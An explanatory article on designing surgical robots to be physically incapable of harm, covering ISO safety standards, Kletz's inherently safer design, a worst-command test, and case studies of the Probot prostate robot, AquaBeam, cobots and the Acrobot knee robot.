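# Robots built to be unable to harm people: surgical robots and the limits of physical incapacity

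## What it means for a robot to be unable to cause harm

A surgical robot is a powered, computer-controlled mechanism that holds or moves instruments in a patient's body. The instruments include scissors, bone drills, laser fibres and blades that cut with electric current. They work by cutting, burning or piercing tissue, so a robot that was unable to injure tissue could not perform surgery.

Engineers cannot protect people from a surgical robot by fencing it off or having it shut down when somebody comes close, as they can with a factory robot. *Surgical and Interventional Robotics* (Kazanzides, Fichtinger and colleagues, 2008) gives the reasons: the patient and staff have to be within the robot's reach, the cutting tool has to touch the patient, and an anaesthetised patient cannot flinch away. Small errors also matter more. *Safety of Surgical Robots and IEC 80601-2-77* (Chinzei, 2019),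 an introduction to the first international safety standard for these machines, notes that an event that is harmless outside the body can be fatal inside it.

Designers can still remove some of the danger through hardware, by making a robot too weak, too slow or too short in the arm to do certain kinds of damage, whatever its software commands. Software rules or the judgement of a trained model must handle the rest, and how much is left to them varies a good deal from one robot to the next. Surgery is the hard case because the robot needs its blade, so designers can't simply remove it.

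### Harm, hazard and risk

*Safety of machinery* (ISO 12100, 2010), the International Organization for Standardization's general standard for machine designers, defines harm as "physical injury or damage to health" and a hazard as a "potential source of harm". Risk combines the probability of the harm with its severity. A scalpel is the same hazard in a closed drawer as in a moving robot arm, but the risk is very low in the drawer and much higher in the arm.

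Taken literally, that definition makes every incision harm. In surgery, harm has to mean only injury beyond what the operation requires, such as a cut in the wrong place, a cut that goes too deep, or a burn on a neighbouring organ. But whether a cut counts as harm then depends on the surgical plan and the patient's anatomy, so one cut can be harm while another of the same force, speed and depth is not.

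ISO tells designers to assume that an unprotected hazard "will sooner or later lead to harm" and to deal with hazards in a set order. They start with inherently safe design, which means changing the machine itself to remove or reduce the hazard. If that is not enough, they add guards and protective devices. Warnings, instructions and training cover whatever risk remains. ISO/IEC's *Safety aspects* (2014), a guide for writers of all kinds of safety standards, explains the order. Protection built into the product is likely to keep working, while experience shows that even good guards fail or get bypassed, and users may not follow instructions. Regulators in most countries treat surgical robots as medical electrical equipment, not machinery, so a different family of standards applies to them, but the guide is meant for both families.

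A draft revision, ISO's *Safety of machinery* (2025), spells out what inherently safe design can look like. The designer can limit the driving force until the moving part is no longer a mechanical hazard, or limit its mass or speed and so its kinetic energy. Gaps between moving parts can be too narrow for a finger to enter, or wide enough that nothing gets crushed. Accessible parts should have no sharp edges, but only "in so far as their purpose allows", and a scalpel goes straight through that exception. (The draft is not in force. It lost a vote in October 2025 and a third version went out for comment in August 2026, according to IBF Solutions, a machine-safety company.)

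### Kletz and "inherently safer"

The idea at the top of ISO's order owes much to the chemical industry, and to one accident in particular. *Flixborough (Nypro UK) Explosion 1st June 1974*, a summary by Britain's Health and Safety Executive (HSE), describes how the operators of the Nypro plant at Flixborough had removed a cracked reactor and joined the reactors on either side with a bypass pipe. On 1 June the bypass burst. A large quantity of cyclohexane, a flammable liquid, escaped as a cloud and exploded, killing 28 workers, 18 of them in the control room.

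The bypass was badly engineered, but Trevor Kletz, then a safety adviser at the chemical company ICI, was more interested in why there had been so much cyclohexane to escape. Kletz explains in *Inherently Safer Plants* that plants of this type converted only a little of the raw material on each pass, so most of it was recirculated repeatedly, hot and under pressure. A more efficient process would have held less of it. He made the general case for keeping smaller stocks of hazardous material in a 1977 lecture and a 1978 article, both called "What You Don't Have, Can't Leak". Flavell-While recounts in *Trevor Kletz* that Flixborough prompted the article. Murphy and Ackroyd still name the bypass as the principal cause in *Flixborough 50 Years On*, but they agree that a smaller stock would have made the release much less severe.

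Kletz recommended using less of the hazardous material, replacing it with something milder, using it under gentler conditions, and limiting the effects of a failure through design instead of added equipment. The equivalents for a robot would be less energy in the motors, a blunter tool, slower movement, and a shorter reach.

He also distinguished inherent safety from passive protection. Fire insulation is passive because it works without anybody switching it on, but it can fall off, or a maintenance crew can remove it and not put it back. A material that does not burn has no such weakness. The same distinction applies to robots. A steel stop bolted on to limit an arm's swing is passive protection, while an arm too short to reach the patient's head is inherently safe in that respect. Software cannot override either limit, but somebody with a spanner can unbolt the stop.

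William Levinson, an engineer writing in CEP (2014), a chemical engineering magazine, defines an inherently safe system as one that is "physically incapable of causing harm" regardless of human mistakes or outside events. He notes that chemical engineers tend to prefer "inherently safer", because "inherently safe" suggests that no risk remains. Dennis Hendershot gives a more substantial reason in CEP (2012). A process can be inherently safer only with respect to a particular hazard, and a change that reduces one hazard will increase or decrease others. Murphy and Ackroyd give the example of a solvent with a lower boiling point, which helps hold back a runaway reaction but is more flammable.

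Sometimes a hazard cannot be removed. Hendershot's example is gasoline, which people buy for the same property that makes it dangerous. A scalpel's edge is likewise both useful and dangerous. A refinery can still keep less gasoline on site, and Kazanzides and colleagues recommend something similar for surgical robots. They say a robot should be only as fast and strong as its job requires, which in most cases means no faster or stronger than the physician. Its reach should also be no larger than necessary, though they concede that this is difficult in practice because patients vary and surgeons work in different ways.

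### Physical limits, written rules and trained values

Three kinds of constraint can stand between a robot and an injury.

A *physical limit* is a property of the hardware (its reach, force, speed, mass, energy or tool) that holds whatever the software commands. For example, a toy car has a physical limit if its motor is too weak to bruise a shin.

A *written rule* is an explicit restriction that software checks or enforces. Many rental scooters slow down when they enter a park because a program compares their position with a map, although their motors could go faster. If the map is out of date, a scooter will speed through the park even though its program is working as written.

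*Trained values* are dispositions to avoid harm that a model learns in training and applies by its own judgement. They can cover cases that no rule-writer thought of, so a chatbot may decline to explain how to poison a neighbour even if it has no rule about neighbours. But the model's judgement can also be wrong, and it is hard to predict where.

Real devices can be hard to classify. Levinson takes his slogan, "can't rather than don't", from the Ford Motor Company, and his main example is a Ford punch press that runs only while the worker presses two buttons, one with each hand. Signs telling workers to keep their hands out had failed to prevent the loss of thousands of fingers and hands across American industry. Levinson writes that the buttons make the accident impossible. But ISO lists two-hand controls among protective devices, one step below inherently safe design, and notes that they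 protect only the person pressing the buttons. A colleague's hand can still be in the press, so a press for two workers needs four buttons.

The two-button control is an interlock, a device that prevents a machine from acting unless a stated condition holds. Whether an interlock is a physical limit depends on the wiring. If the buttons open and close the motor's power circuit, no program can override them. If they send a signal to a program that decides whether to run the motor, the interlock is a rule written in software rather than a physical limit.

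### The worst-command test

The way to distinguish physical limits from other safeguards is to ask what injury would still be possible if the software issued the worst possible command at the worst possible moment. The test is the same whether the cause is a programming error, an intruder on the network or a model with poor judgement. Written rules and trained values don't count as protection, because both are part of the software that the test assumes has gone wrong.

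The draft revision of ISO 12100 requires designers to consider the most severe harm that could realistically come from each hazard, even if the probability is low. Its list of causes of malfunction includes software errors, security breaches and "unintended self-evolving behaviour of applied artificial intelligence".

Kazanzides and colleagues work through a close relative of the test. In their example a fault in a power amplifier sends full voltage to one of the robot's motors. The controller sees the joint drifting from its intended position and tries to correct it, without effect. A common remedy is to have the control software cut the motor's power through a relay once the error passes a threshold. The joint then ends up off target by at most

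$$\Delta P_{max} = E + V_{max}\,\Delta T + \Delta P_{off}$$

where *E* is the threshold, *V*max the joint's top speed, Δ*T* the interval between the controller's checks, and Δ*P*off the distance the joint coasts after the power goes off. Take some invented numbers for a sliding joint: a threshold of 1 millimetre, a top speed of 200 millimetres per second, a check every 5 milliseconds and 2 millimetres of coasting. The overshoot is then 1 + 1 + 2 = 4 millimetres. Kazanzides and colleagues say that several millimetres is not unusual, that some operations can tolerate a single jump of that size, and that others plainly cannot. For those, the designer has to lower the top speed or give up on a motor-driven robot altogether.

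But this analysis assumes that a part breaks while the software still works correctly. The worst-command test is harsher because it allows for faulty software, which can't be relied on to trip the relay. The threshold and the checking interval therefore no longer count in the calculation. The joint keeps moving until it hits something, and only its speed, strength and range of travel limit the damage.

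ROBODOC, a robot that mills bone for hip and knee replacements, has a cutter driven by compressed air, which a valve turns on and off. Its designers worried that a valve stuck open could start the cutter while the surgeon was changing the bit. Adding a second valve in series would not have reliably prevented this, because if one valve stuck open, the other would hide the fault and the system would again depend on a single valve. The designers settled on an on-screen instruction to disconnect the air supply before touching the bit. No command can spin the cutter once the air hose is off, but removing it depends on a person following an instruction, which ISO ranks as the least reliable kind of safety measure.

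The test measures how severe a harm could be, not how likely it is, so a robot can do badly on it and still have an excellent safety record. It also does not cover harm that begins without a command. Chinzei lists electric shock, toxic materials and infection among the dangers of medical equipment, and a robot can cause all three without moving.

### The same arm with a sponge and a scalpel

A hypothetical robot arm has motors that can push with no more than 5 newtons, roughly the weight of half a litre of water, and holds a sponge with a face of 10 square centimetres. If the arm presses the sponge against a patient's forearm as hard as it can, the pressure is about 5 kilopascals, so the worst any command can do is dampen the skin.

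Now a nurse swaps the sponge for a scalpel. The blade touches the skin along 5 millimetres, with an edge a hundredth of a millimetre wide. The robot still pushes with 5 newtons, but the contact area is 20,000 times smaller, so the pressure rises by the same factor, to about 100 megapascals. The same command to the same robot arm now cuts open the forearm. Such swaps are routine. Chinzei notes that surgical instruments are usually detachable so that staff can exchange and sterilise them.

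A sponge can also cause harm. Held over the nose and mouth of an unconscious patient, it can suffocate them with hardly any force. A push too light to notice on the forearm could damage an eye or exposed brain tissue, and limits on contact force for factory arms vary by body region for the same reason. A patient under anaesthetic also cannot pull away from a blade or a sponge, as an awake patient could. The claim "this arm cannot cause harm" is therefore too incomplete to check. It needs to specify a hazard, a tool, a body part and a setting, as in "this arm, holding a sponge, cannot cut the forearm of a patient on the table."

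### Three ways of running a surgical robot

The possible sources of a bad command depend on how the surgeon and the robot divide the work. *A Timeline of Clinical Applications of Robots in Cranial Neurosurgery* uses a common classification of surgical robots as supervisory-controlled, shared-control or telesurgical.

A supervisory-controlled robot carries out a plan on its own. With ROBODOC, the surgeon places a three-dimensional model of the implant on a CT scan of the patient's bone. Registration, done in the operating theatre, then matches the scan's coordinates to the patient's body. In early versions, surgeons did this by fixing three metal pins in the bone before the scan and later touching them with the robot's probe. The robot then mills the cavity while the surgeon watches, with an emergency stop in case something unexpected happens. *Orthopedic surgical robotic systems in knee arthroplasty*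 describes this safeguard for autonomous systems in general. If the registration is off by 3 millimetres, the whole cut is too, even when the robot follows the plan exactly.

Under shared control, the surgeon and the robot hold the same instrument. The robot may steady the surgeon's hand or push back when the tool moves somewhere it should not go.

A teleoperated robot reproduces the movements of a surgeon at a console. The best-known example is the da Vinci, made by the American company Intuitive Surgical. The surgeon moves a pair of handles, and arms at the bedside repeat the motion with instruments inside the patient. The da Vinci can filter out the surgeon's tremor, but according to Chinzei it does not automatically plan its own movements.

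Reviewers also rank surgical robots by level of autonomy, though they do not apply the levels consistently. *Surgery 4.0* puts programmed bone milling at level 4 on a scale that ends at 5. *Levels of autonomy in FDA-cleared surgical robots* describes level 2 as preprogrammed actions for a specific task, using information from the surgeon, which seems to fit milling just as well. The bottom of the scale is clearer. At level 1, the surgeon controls every movement directly, by console or by hand. *Artificial Intelligence in Oncologic Thoracic Surgery* puts 86% of the surgical robots cleared by the US Food and Drug Administration at this level.

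A surgeon who directly controls a robot cannot always see everything it does. During keyhole surgery, the surgeon has to concentrate on the picture from inside the body and cannot also watch the arms moving above the patient. The standard that Chinzei describes allows an assistant or a nurse to watch the arms and react if one is about to trap someone.

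## The Probot: a prostate robot confined by a metal frame

The Probot was a supervisory-controlled robot for prostate surgery. The surgeon marked out the tissue to remove, and the robot cut it away on its own. A metal frame confined the cutter to a region about the size of a large prostate. Brian Davies's group at Imperial College London developed the robot with urologists from London's Institute of Urology and Guy's Hospital. According to Davies, in *A review of robotics in surgery* (2000), an early version treated its first patient in April 1991. That was the first time a robot had actively removed tissue from a patient, about five months before ROBODOC.

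The prostate is a small gland at the base of the bladder. The urethra, which carries urine out of the body, runs through it, so when the gland enlarges with age it can squeeze the urethra and slow the flow of urine. Imperial College London's *Introduction to the prostate* describes the usual operation. The surgeon passes a steel tube called a resectoscope through the penis and into the gland. The tube holds a telescope, channels for rinsing fluid and a high-voltage wire loop, which the surgeon uses to shave away the enlarged tissue from the inside, chip by chip.

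The surgery isn't especially difficult for an expert, but mistakes are serious. Imperial College London's *Why use a robot?* lists the main ones. Cutting too deep into the capsule, the shell around the gland, causes bleeding. Damage to the sphincter muscles or their nerves can leave the patient incontinent, and a cut through into the rectum can cause an infection.

Davies thought the operation suited a robot unusually well. It mostly consists of removing tissue in bulk, which doesn't take great accuracy, and the pelvis holds the prostate fairly still. A scan taken at the start of the operation therefore stays accurate enough to guide the cutting, which wouldn't be true for most soft organs.

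### The case against an industrial arm

The group began in 1988 with a Puma 560, an industrial arm with a shoulder, elbow and wrist. It worked in the laboratory, but only after the engineers mounted two extra frameworks on it to get the shapes they needed. The resulting machine could move in eight independent ways.

Davies's main objection to the Puma arm was its reach. He felt that an industrial robot designed to move through a large space was "intrinsically less safe" than a mechanism whose movements and forces suited one task. Another team had used a Puma in brain surgery in 1985 to hold a guide beside the patient's head, with the arm locked and its power off while the surgeon drilled. The prostate robot would have to move a live cutter inside the patient with its motors on. Westinghouse, which later bought the Puma's manufacturer, had a similar worry and refused to allow any surgical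 use, because the arm was meant to work behind a barrier.

He also argued that a machine with only a few kinds of movement can run a short program, which is easier to prove correct.

The case for special-purpose robots is weaker on cost and on the historical record. Davies expected them to be cheaper than modified industrial arms, but Jonathan Goddard, the curator of a urology museum, wrote in Urology News (2014) that the Probot was too expensive to market. ROBODOC was a modified industrial robot, and by the time of Davies's review surgeons in Frankfurt had used it in more than 2,000 operations. Its safety came mostly from sensors and software, which halted the cutting if the forces rose too high or the leg shifted by more than 2 millimetres. So an industrial arm could be made acceptable for surgery, though this approach relies much more on the software working correctly.

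### From a hand-moved frame to a robot

Before adding motors, the group tested the geometry with a manually powered "safety frame". Surgeons used it on 40 patients, with good results according to Davies. The first robot was a motorised version of that frame. Parekattil and Moran (2010), in *Robotic instrumentation*, date its first operation to 25 March 1991, at Shaftesbury Hospital in London, slightly earlier than Davies does.

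The group treated five patients with that machine. They then built a second version, properly called the Probot, which could carry an ultrasound probe, and tested it at Guy's. Goddard puts the total at around 30 successful operations, after practice on potatoes. Thirty is too few to establish much about safety, because even if none of those patients had come to serious harm, the true rate could still have been as high as one in ten. In *Robotic aided transurethral resection of the prostate*, Harris, Mei and colleagues (1996) called the early results promising but wanted more patients and longer follow-up.

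### How the frame confines the cutter

*Frame for medical implement* (Wickham, Davies and colleagues, 1991), the patent for the frame, describes a fixed metal ring with a second ring that turns against it on rollers. A curved bow spans the turning ring, and a block holding the resectoscope slides along the bow. Turning the ring carries the instrument around in a circle, and sliding the block tilts it.

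The curve of the bow makes the instrument pivot about a point inside the patient, although there is no joint there. Beyond that point, the instrument's tip sweeps out a cone. The surgeon positions the frame so that the cone's apex lies at the verumontanum, a landmark inside the prostate, and its base lies at the neck of the bladder. Cuts beyond the verumontanum may damage the sphincter.

The Probot had three axes of movement for the instrument and a fourth for the cutting wire. The patent describes a motorised frame in which small gears drive the ring and the block while a computer compares their positions with the plan. Motors can also move the instrument in and out to lengthen the region it cuts.

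Wickham and colleagues wrote that with the hand-operated version, nothing outside the permitted cone would be cut even if the surgeon's hand slipped. The same metal frame limits the motors. Adding adjustable stops to the frame makes the cone smaller, and clipping on a shaped guard changes the outline of the cone's base.

### What happens in an operation

Imperial College London's *Operational strategy* sets out four stages. The surgeon starts with the instrument at the bladder neck and moves it under computer control to the verumontanum to measure the length of the gland. The surgeon, rather than a sensor, identifies this landmark on a video picture from inside the prostate.

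An ultrasound probe then replaces the cutter in the resectoscope. The robot draws the probe back 5 millimetres at a time and records a scan at each step. The computer stacks the scans into a three-dimensional image.

Next, the surgeon marks each scan with a light pen, outlining the tissue to remove. The computer works out a set of overlapping cones that will clear it, and the surgeon can shorten cones or switch them off if they mostly duplicate one another.

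The cutting starts at the bladder neck and works back towards the verumontanum. According to Imperial College London's *Prostate cutting sequence*, the robot makes one cut near the urethra, turns a little and cuts again, until it has completed a ring. It then reverses direction and cuts a slightly larger ring, continuing outwards until it reaches the surgeon's line. Where the line is irregular, the outer rings are incomplete. Neighbouring cuts overlap so that no tissue remains between them. When the robot finishes a cone, it draws back a little and begins another.

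The engineers had the motors move one axis at a time because a simple controller is easier to make safe than a complex one. This leaves small steps in the tissue, whereas combined movements could have cut smooth curves.

The surgeon watches the video and a diagram of the cuts, and can stop the robot at any time. The surgeon can then change the cutting speed and continue, or end the procedure.

### The size of the reachable region

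*Articulated arm for medical procedures*, a patent, describes a later design from Singapore with the same basic geometry as the Probot, a tool on a curved arch that turns about an axis. For prostate surgery, it recommends an arch with a radius of 250 to 300 millimetres and a travel of 0 to 40 degrees. The arch can turn 180 degrees either way, so the tool can reach all the way round.

Suppose the cutter can reach any point up to a distance *L* beyond the pivot, and the tool can tilt by up to an angle *θ* from the axis. The reachable region is then a cone with a rounded base, and its volume is

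$$V = \frac{2\pi}{3}L^3(1-\cos\theta)$$

With an illustrative *L* of 40 millimetres and the full 40 degrees of tilt, the cutter can reach about 26 millimetres from the axis, and the volume is about 31 millilitres. Halving the tilt with a stop at 20 degrees reduces the reach to 14 millimetres and the volume to 8 millilitres, about a quarter of what it was.

But the arm can also slide the pivot itself along the axis, to suit prostates of different lengths. If it can slide by a distance *d*, the volume that a bad command could reach grows to

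$$V_{total} = V + \pi(L\sin\theta)^2 d$$

A 20-millimetre slide increases the volume of the 40-degree cone from 31 to 73 millilitres and that of the 20-degree cone from 8 to 20, so a stop on the arch is not enough on its own. The Singapore design has a hard stop, a solid part that blocks motion beyond a fixed point, at each end of the arch's travel. It also has movable limit stops on the slide, which keep the tool within a safe limit even if the software driving the slide's motor is wrong.

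A loose stop on the arch causes only a small cutting error, because the arch is about 250 millimetres from the pivot and the cutter only 40. If the stop gives way by 1 millimetre, the cutter moves about 0.16 millimetres too far. The geometry does not reduce errors in placing the frame, so if the frame sits 5 millimetres too far down the urethra, the whole cone is 5 millimetres too far down as well.

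One of the stops on the arch is fixed, and somebody screws the other into one of a row of holes, using the hole the software recommends for the size of the target. Once screwed in, the stop is a physical limit that no command can push the arch past, but a wrong measurement beforehand could put it in the wrong place. A cautious team would want to check the recommendation by some other means.

### The Probot and the worst-command test

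Harris and colleagues claimed that the Probot could not move outside its small working region, "removing the possibility of trauma in the case of a malfunction". The first part of this claim is a strong result. A Puma with faulty software could swing its tool out through the side of the patient or into a nurse. If the Probot's frame is in the right place and holds firm, no command can take the cutter beyond a few centimetres of tissue, most of which the surgeon meant to remove.

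The second half doesn't follow, because the reachable region and the safe region are different shapes. The frame lets the cutter reach a cone, or a row of cones, about the size of a large prostate. The surgeon draws a smaller, irregular outline, and only the program keeps the cutter inside it. That outline is a programmed boundary, a limit that software computes and enforces through the motors, so it doesn't count under the worst-command test.

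If a patient's capsule lies 20 millimetres from the axis, the 40-degree cone still lets the cutter reach 26 millimetres, so a bad command could drive it 6 millimetres past the capsule. *Articulated arm for medical procedures* says that cutting there can cause incontinence, impotence or "torrential bleeding", since nerves run just behind the capsule and large blood vessels usually lie outside it. Setting the stops for a smaller gland reduces the danger but can't remove it entirely unless the gland is the same shape as the cone.

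The sphincter is safe only if the frame is placed correctly. When the tip of the cone is at the verumontanum, the cutter cannot reach the muscle. If the surgeon misjudges this landmark, or the robot's supporting stand shifts after the surgeon has locked it, the frame will confine the cutter just as firmly to the wrong place, because the steel stops limit movement only relative to the frame.

The cutter can do harm even when it stays where it should. A hot wire held still can burn deeper than intended, so the Singapore design's software switches on the cutting power only if the tool is moving. Cutting inside the gland can also cause bleeding. An account from the Imperial project, reproduced in *Surgical Robotics archives vol.2*, mentions the danger of the patient's body absorbing the fluid used for rinsing. A slow robot could increase that risk by making the operation longer.

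The surgeon's stop control helps with many of these dangers if the surgeon notices in time. If the stop command passes through the faulty software, it may not work, and it does not count as a safeguard under the test.

The frame therefore justifies a narrower claim than Harris and colleagues made. If the frame is in the right position, the robot cannot cut anything beyond the region set by its stops. This still prevents the gross accidents that Davies feared with the Puma, without relying on software.

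### Software inside the frame

The group's publications suggest that they didn't think the metal frame was enough to make the robot safe. In 1992 they phrased a paper's title as a question, "Mechanical Constraints – The Answer to Safe Robotic Surgery?" *Prostatic resection* (Davies, Ng and Hibberd, 1993) described the same robot "with special emphasis on software methods to ensure system safety", and its requirements for use in the operating theatre included safe recovery from errors and an effective display for the surgeon.

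The frame stops an error of 10 centimetres, which could kill the patient. An error of 5 millimetres may fall well inside the frame's limits, so the program and the person watching have to prevent it. The frame also leaves less for the software to prevent, so the engineers can keep the program simple enough to check.

Other engineers have used stronger words for similar combinations. In *Design and control issues for intrinsically safe medical robots*, Poignet, Dombre and colleagues (2003) apply the phrase "intrinsically safe" to two robots from LIRMM, a robotics laboratory in Montpellier. Hippocrate moves an ultrasound probe over a patient's skin to examine arteries. Dermarob carries a powered blade that shaves off thin layers of skin for grafts. Both are active robots, meaning their motors move the tool while it is touching the patient.

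It is at least plausible to call Hippocrate "intrinsically safe". Its probe is blunt, and if the motors are too weak to press dangerously hard, no command can do much damage with it. The description is much harder to defend for Dermarob, because a blade that can take a thin layer of skin can take a thicker one if it presses harder or tilts. Limits on speed and force can make Dermarob safer than an ordinary arm with the same blade, but not safe in the sense that is plausible for Hippocrate. Using the same term for both robots hides this difference.

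### AquaBeam: the same operation with a jet of water

Another robot for the same operation did reach the market. The AquaBeam, from the Californian company PROCEPT BioRobotics, removes prostate tissue with a high-energy water jet instead of a hot wire. According to the review *Minimally invasive treatments for benign prostatic hyperplasia* (2026), it combines a telescope in the urethra with live ultrasound from the rectum and planning software. The surgeon defines a contour on the ultrasound image, and the robot follows it by itself. *Surgical robotic systems* counts the AquaBeam among the first endoscopic robots to perform surgery on their own.

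The surgeon draws and the machine cuts, much as with the Probot, but the physical limits work differently. A steel stop can block a wire loop, but with a water jet it can limit only where the nozzle goes, not how far the water travels after leaving it. The depth of the cut depends on the pressure, the distance to the tissue and how long the jet stays in one place. The nearest thing to a hard stop on depth would be a pump too weak to drive the jet through the capsule at close range.

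The water jet doesn't heat the tissue, so it can't burn nerves near the cut. But it also doesn't seal blood vessels as it cuts, as the hot wire does. Hendershot described this kind of trade-off in chemical plants. According to the 2026 review, surgeons may manage the bleeding afterwards by sealing vessels at the bladder neck with an electric current, then using a catheter to rinse the bladder or press a small balloon gently against the wound.

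The main evidence on the AquaBeam comes from WATER, a trial that compared it with the standard hot-wire operation. According to *WATER versus WATER II 2-Year Update*, the trial was double-blind and enrolled men aged 45 to 80 with prostates of 30 to 80 millilitres at 17 centres between November 2015 and December 2016. *Surgical robotic systems* describes the two treatments as equally effective.

A second trial, WATER II, tested the robot on larger prostates, of 80 to 150 millilitres. *Aquablation therapy in large prostates (80–150 cc) for lower urinary tract symptoms* reports that the trial enrolled 101 men at 16 centres in the United States and Canada. It had no comparison group, and the manufacturer paid for it.

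*WATER versus WATER II 5‐year update* gives the longer-term results for men who had the waterjet treatment:

| | WATER, before | WATER, 5 years | WATER II, before | WATER II, 5 years |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Symptom score (0 to 35, lower is better) | 22.9 | 7.0 | 23.2 | 6.8 |
| Peak urine flow (ml per second) | 9.4 | 17.3 | 8.7 | 17.1 |
| Men taking no prostate medication | – | 99% | – | 94% |

These good results lasted, but they mostly measure whether the operation worked. The trials' entry rules are better evidence of which harms worried the investigators. WATER excluded men on blood thinners and men with a damaged sphincter. *First Multi-Center All-Comers Study for the Aquablation Procedure* describes a later study, also paid for by the manufacturer, that accepted a much wider range of prostates, from 20 to 150 millilitres. It still excluded men who had a bleeding disorder, couldn't stop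 taking blood thinners or would refuse a transfusion. The investigators evidently expected to have to manage the risk of bleeding even when the robot worked as designed.

Records of everyone a hospital treats are a better place to look for rare injuries. Porreca, D'Agostino and colleagues (2026), in *Aquablation/AquaBeam Waterjet Therapy for Benign Prostatic Hyperplasia*, reviewed the records of 218 consecutive men at three Italian centres for symptoms, continence, ejaculation and complications over three years. That is a reasonable number for judging common side effects, but an injury that happens once in 500 operations would be missing from a group of that size about two times in three. None of these studies tests a bad command. Finding out what the AquaBeam could do under one would require running the pump at full pressure, with the nozzle as close to the capsule as the hardware allows,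 and measuring how deep the jet cuts.

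## Robots that guide the surgeon's hand: passive joints and programmed boundaries

The Probot cut by itself inside a metal frame. When the surgeon keeps hold of the tool and the robot only restricts where it can go, a stricter physical limit becomes possible, because the designer can leave out the motors that would move the tool. Michael Peshkin and Edward Colgate, engineers at Northwestern University near Chicago, built such machines in the mid-1990s and named them cobots. Peshkin and Colgate (1996), in *"Cobots" work with people*, proposed them for surgery and for car assembly, where an ordinary robot strong enough for the job would be too dangerous to touch. (The name has since spread to factory arms with ordinary motors, which rely on different protections.)

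### A motor that can only steer

The simplest cobot is an upright wheel on a flat surface, with a handle on top. A motor steers the wheel, much as handlebars steer a bicycle, but the wheel rolls only when somebody pushes the handle. Peshkin and Colgate wrote that "no amount of malevolent steering" by the computer could make the device move on its own.

Away from any boundary, the user should hardly notice the wheel. A sensor measures how hard the user is pushing sideways, and the motor turns the wheel towards the push, so that it behaves like a caster on an office chair. Colgate, Peshkin and Wannasuphoprasit (1996), in *Nonholonomic Haptic Display*, worked out how fast it has to turn. A wheel that rolls at speed *u* while turning at a rate *ω* accelerates sideways at *uω*. A free object of mass *M*, pushed sideways with a force *F*, accelerates at *F*/*M*. For the wheel to feel like a free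 object the two must be equal, so

$$\omega = \frac{F}{uM}$$

Suppose the device has a mass of 5 kilograms, rolls at half a metre per second and gets a sideways push of 10 newtons. The wheel must steer at 4 radians per second, or about two-thirds of a revolution per second. If the device rolls at a tenth of that speed, the wheel must steer ten times as fast, and at a standstill the required rate is undefined. The prototype's software therefore capped the steering rate, and users had to push noticeably harder to change direction at low speed. That would matter in surgery, where most movements are slow.

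At the edge of a forbidden area, the software stops following the user's push and turns the wheel parallel to the edge. The user can slide along the edge or pull away from it, but cannot push through it because the wheel does not roll sideways. This creates a hard, smooth wall without a strong motor. Brakes are also passive, but Colgate and colleagues explain that brakes work badly on slanted walls. A device with one brake for each of two perpendicular slides can only approximate a 45-degree wall as a staircase, and the handle jams on the steps.

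A surgical tool also has to tilt and move in three dimensions, which one wheel on a table can't control. In *Passive robots and haptic displays based on nonholonomic elements*, Peshkin, Colgate and Moore (1996) replaced the wheel with a ball held between rollers for use in a jointed arm. The ball links two joints so that they turn in a set ratio. The motor can change this ratio but cannot turn the joints.

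### What can still go wrong with a passive cobot

An ordinary robot carrying only a few pounds can quickly build up enough energy to kill, according to Peshkin and colleagues. A passive robot's energy of motion comes only from the user, so no hardware or software failure can produce high speeds. It does very well on the worst-command test because the computer cannot start the tool moving if nobody is pushing.

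While the surgeon is pushing, a bad command can still do harm. It can turn the wheel almost at a right angle to the push, so a blade the surgeon is guiding along a bone could veer towards a nerve. The command cannot drive the blade back against the push. The software could also fail to enforce the programmed boundary, leaving the surgeon with an unguided tool, as in ordinary surgery.

Even with correct software, the handle can cross the wall. The wheel slips if the user pushes hard enough. In the prototype, the wheel also began to turn only after the handle had crossed the boundary, so a faster approach went deeper. With invented but reasonable numbers, if the handle hits the wall head-on at 200 millimetres per second and the wheel takes 20 milliseconds to swing round, the handle ends up about 2.5 millimetres inside. Colgate and colleagues did not find this a serious problem in the prototype,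 but it could be one for a surgeon cutting near an artery.

The passive joints also have no effect on the cutting tool's own motor, so a spinning bone cutter injures whatever it touches, even when the arm is still.

*Cobot Control* (Wannasuphoprasit, Gillespie and colleagues, 1997) describes a cobot's constraint forces as "mechanical in origin, yet software defined". In the terms used for the Probot, the cobot's inability to move by itself is a physical limit, but the position of its wall is a written rule.

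### Acrobot: weak motors and a clamped knee

Brian Davies's group at Imperial College London kept motors in its robots. Morad, Ulbricht and colleagues, in *Active constraint control for the surgical robotic platform with concentric connector joints*, trace the idea to the group's prostate robot, whose mechanical constraint the engineers developed further for knee replacement. The knee robot was called the Acrobot, short for "active constraint robot". In a knee replacement, the surgeon cuts away the worn ends of the thigh bone and shin bone and fits an implant in their place. The bone has to match the implant closely, and ligaments, tendons and a major artery are nearby.

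*Active-constraint robots*, a patent by Harris, Davies and Jakopec (2006), describes a small robot carrying a rotary cutter, which the surgeon guides by a handle containing a force sensor. The robot sits at the end of a larger positioning arm. Once the arm is in place, staff lock it and disconnect its power, so no command can move it during the cutting. Clamps grip the exposed ends of both bones and hold them to a frame on the operating table.

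Two motors tilt the cutter by about 30 degrees either way, and a third slides it in and out over 20 to 35 centimetres. Harris and colleagues say they kept this space relatively small for safety. If those distances are measured from the pivot, the cutter can reach a volume of about 12 litres, compared with the 31 millilitres worked out earlier for a prostate frame with hard stops. The whole knee fits inside that volume, including the artery behind it. *Towards Miniaturised Collaborative Haptic Robots for Computer Aided Knee Surgery* (Souipas, Laws and colleagues, 2022) reports that the Imperial team later accepted that the reach was larger than the operation needed.

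The hardware alone therefore does little to keep the cutter away from the wrong tissue. That depends on a programmed boundary around the bone that the surgeon plans to remove. Well inside the boundary, the robot moves at a speed proportional to the surgeon's push:

$$v = A\,F$$

If *A* is 5 millimetres per second for each newton, a 10-newton push moves the cutter at 50 millimetres per second. In a strip just inside the boundary, the software gradually reduces *A* and makes the joints stiffer. At the boundary *A* is zero, and pushing commands no movement. Without the strip, the cutter would cross the boundary before the software reacted, get thrown back and cross again, vibrating at the edge.

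The Acrobot's motors, unlike a cobot's, can move the tool. If a faulty sensor registered a 10-newton push when nobody was touching the handle, the motors would move the cutter at 50 millimetres per second, whereas the same fault in a cobot would only turn the wheel.

### The boundary as a spring

Once the cutter is past the boundary, the motors push it back towards the nearest permitted point. In its simplest form the resisting force is

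$$F = k\,d$$

where *d* is the depth past the boundary and *k* the stiffness. This is the law of a spring, and a spring resists only after something has compressed it. If the stiffness is 20 newtons per millimetre and the surgeon pushes with 50 newtons, the cutter comes to rest 50/20 = 2.5 millimetres too far. Harris and colleagues say openly that the cutter must never enter the forbidden region, and that preventing this completely would take "very large and powerful motors".

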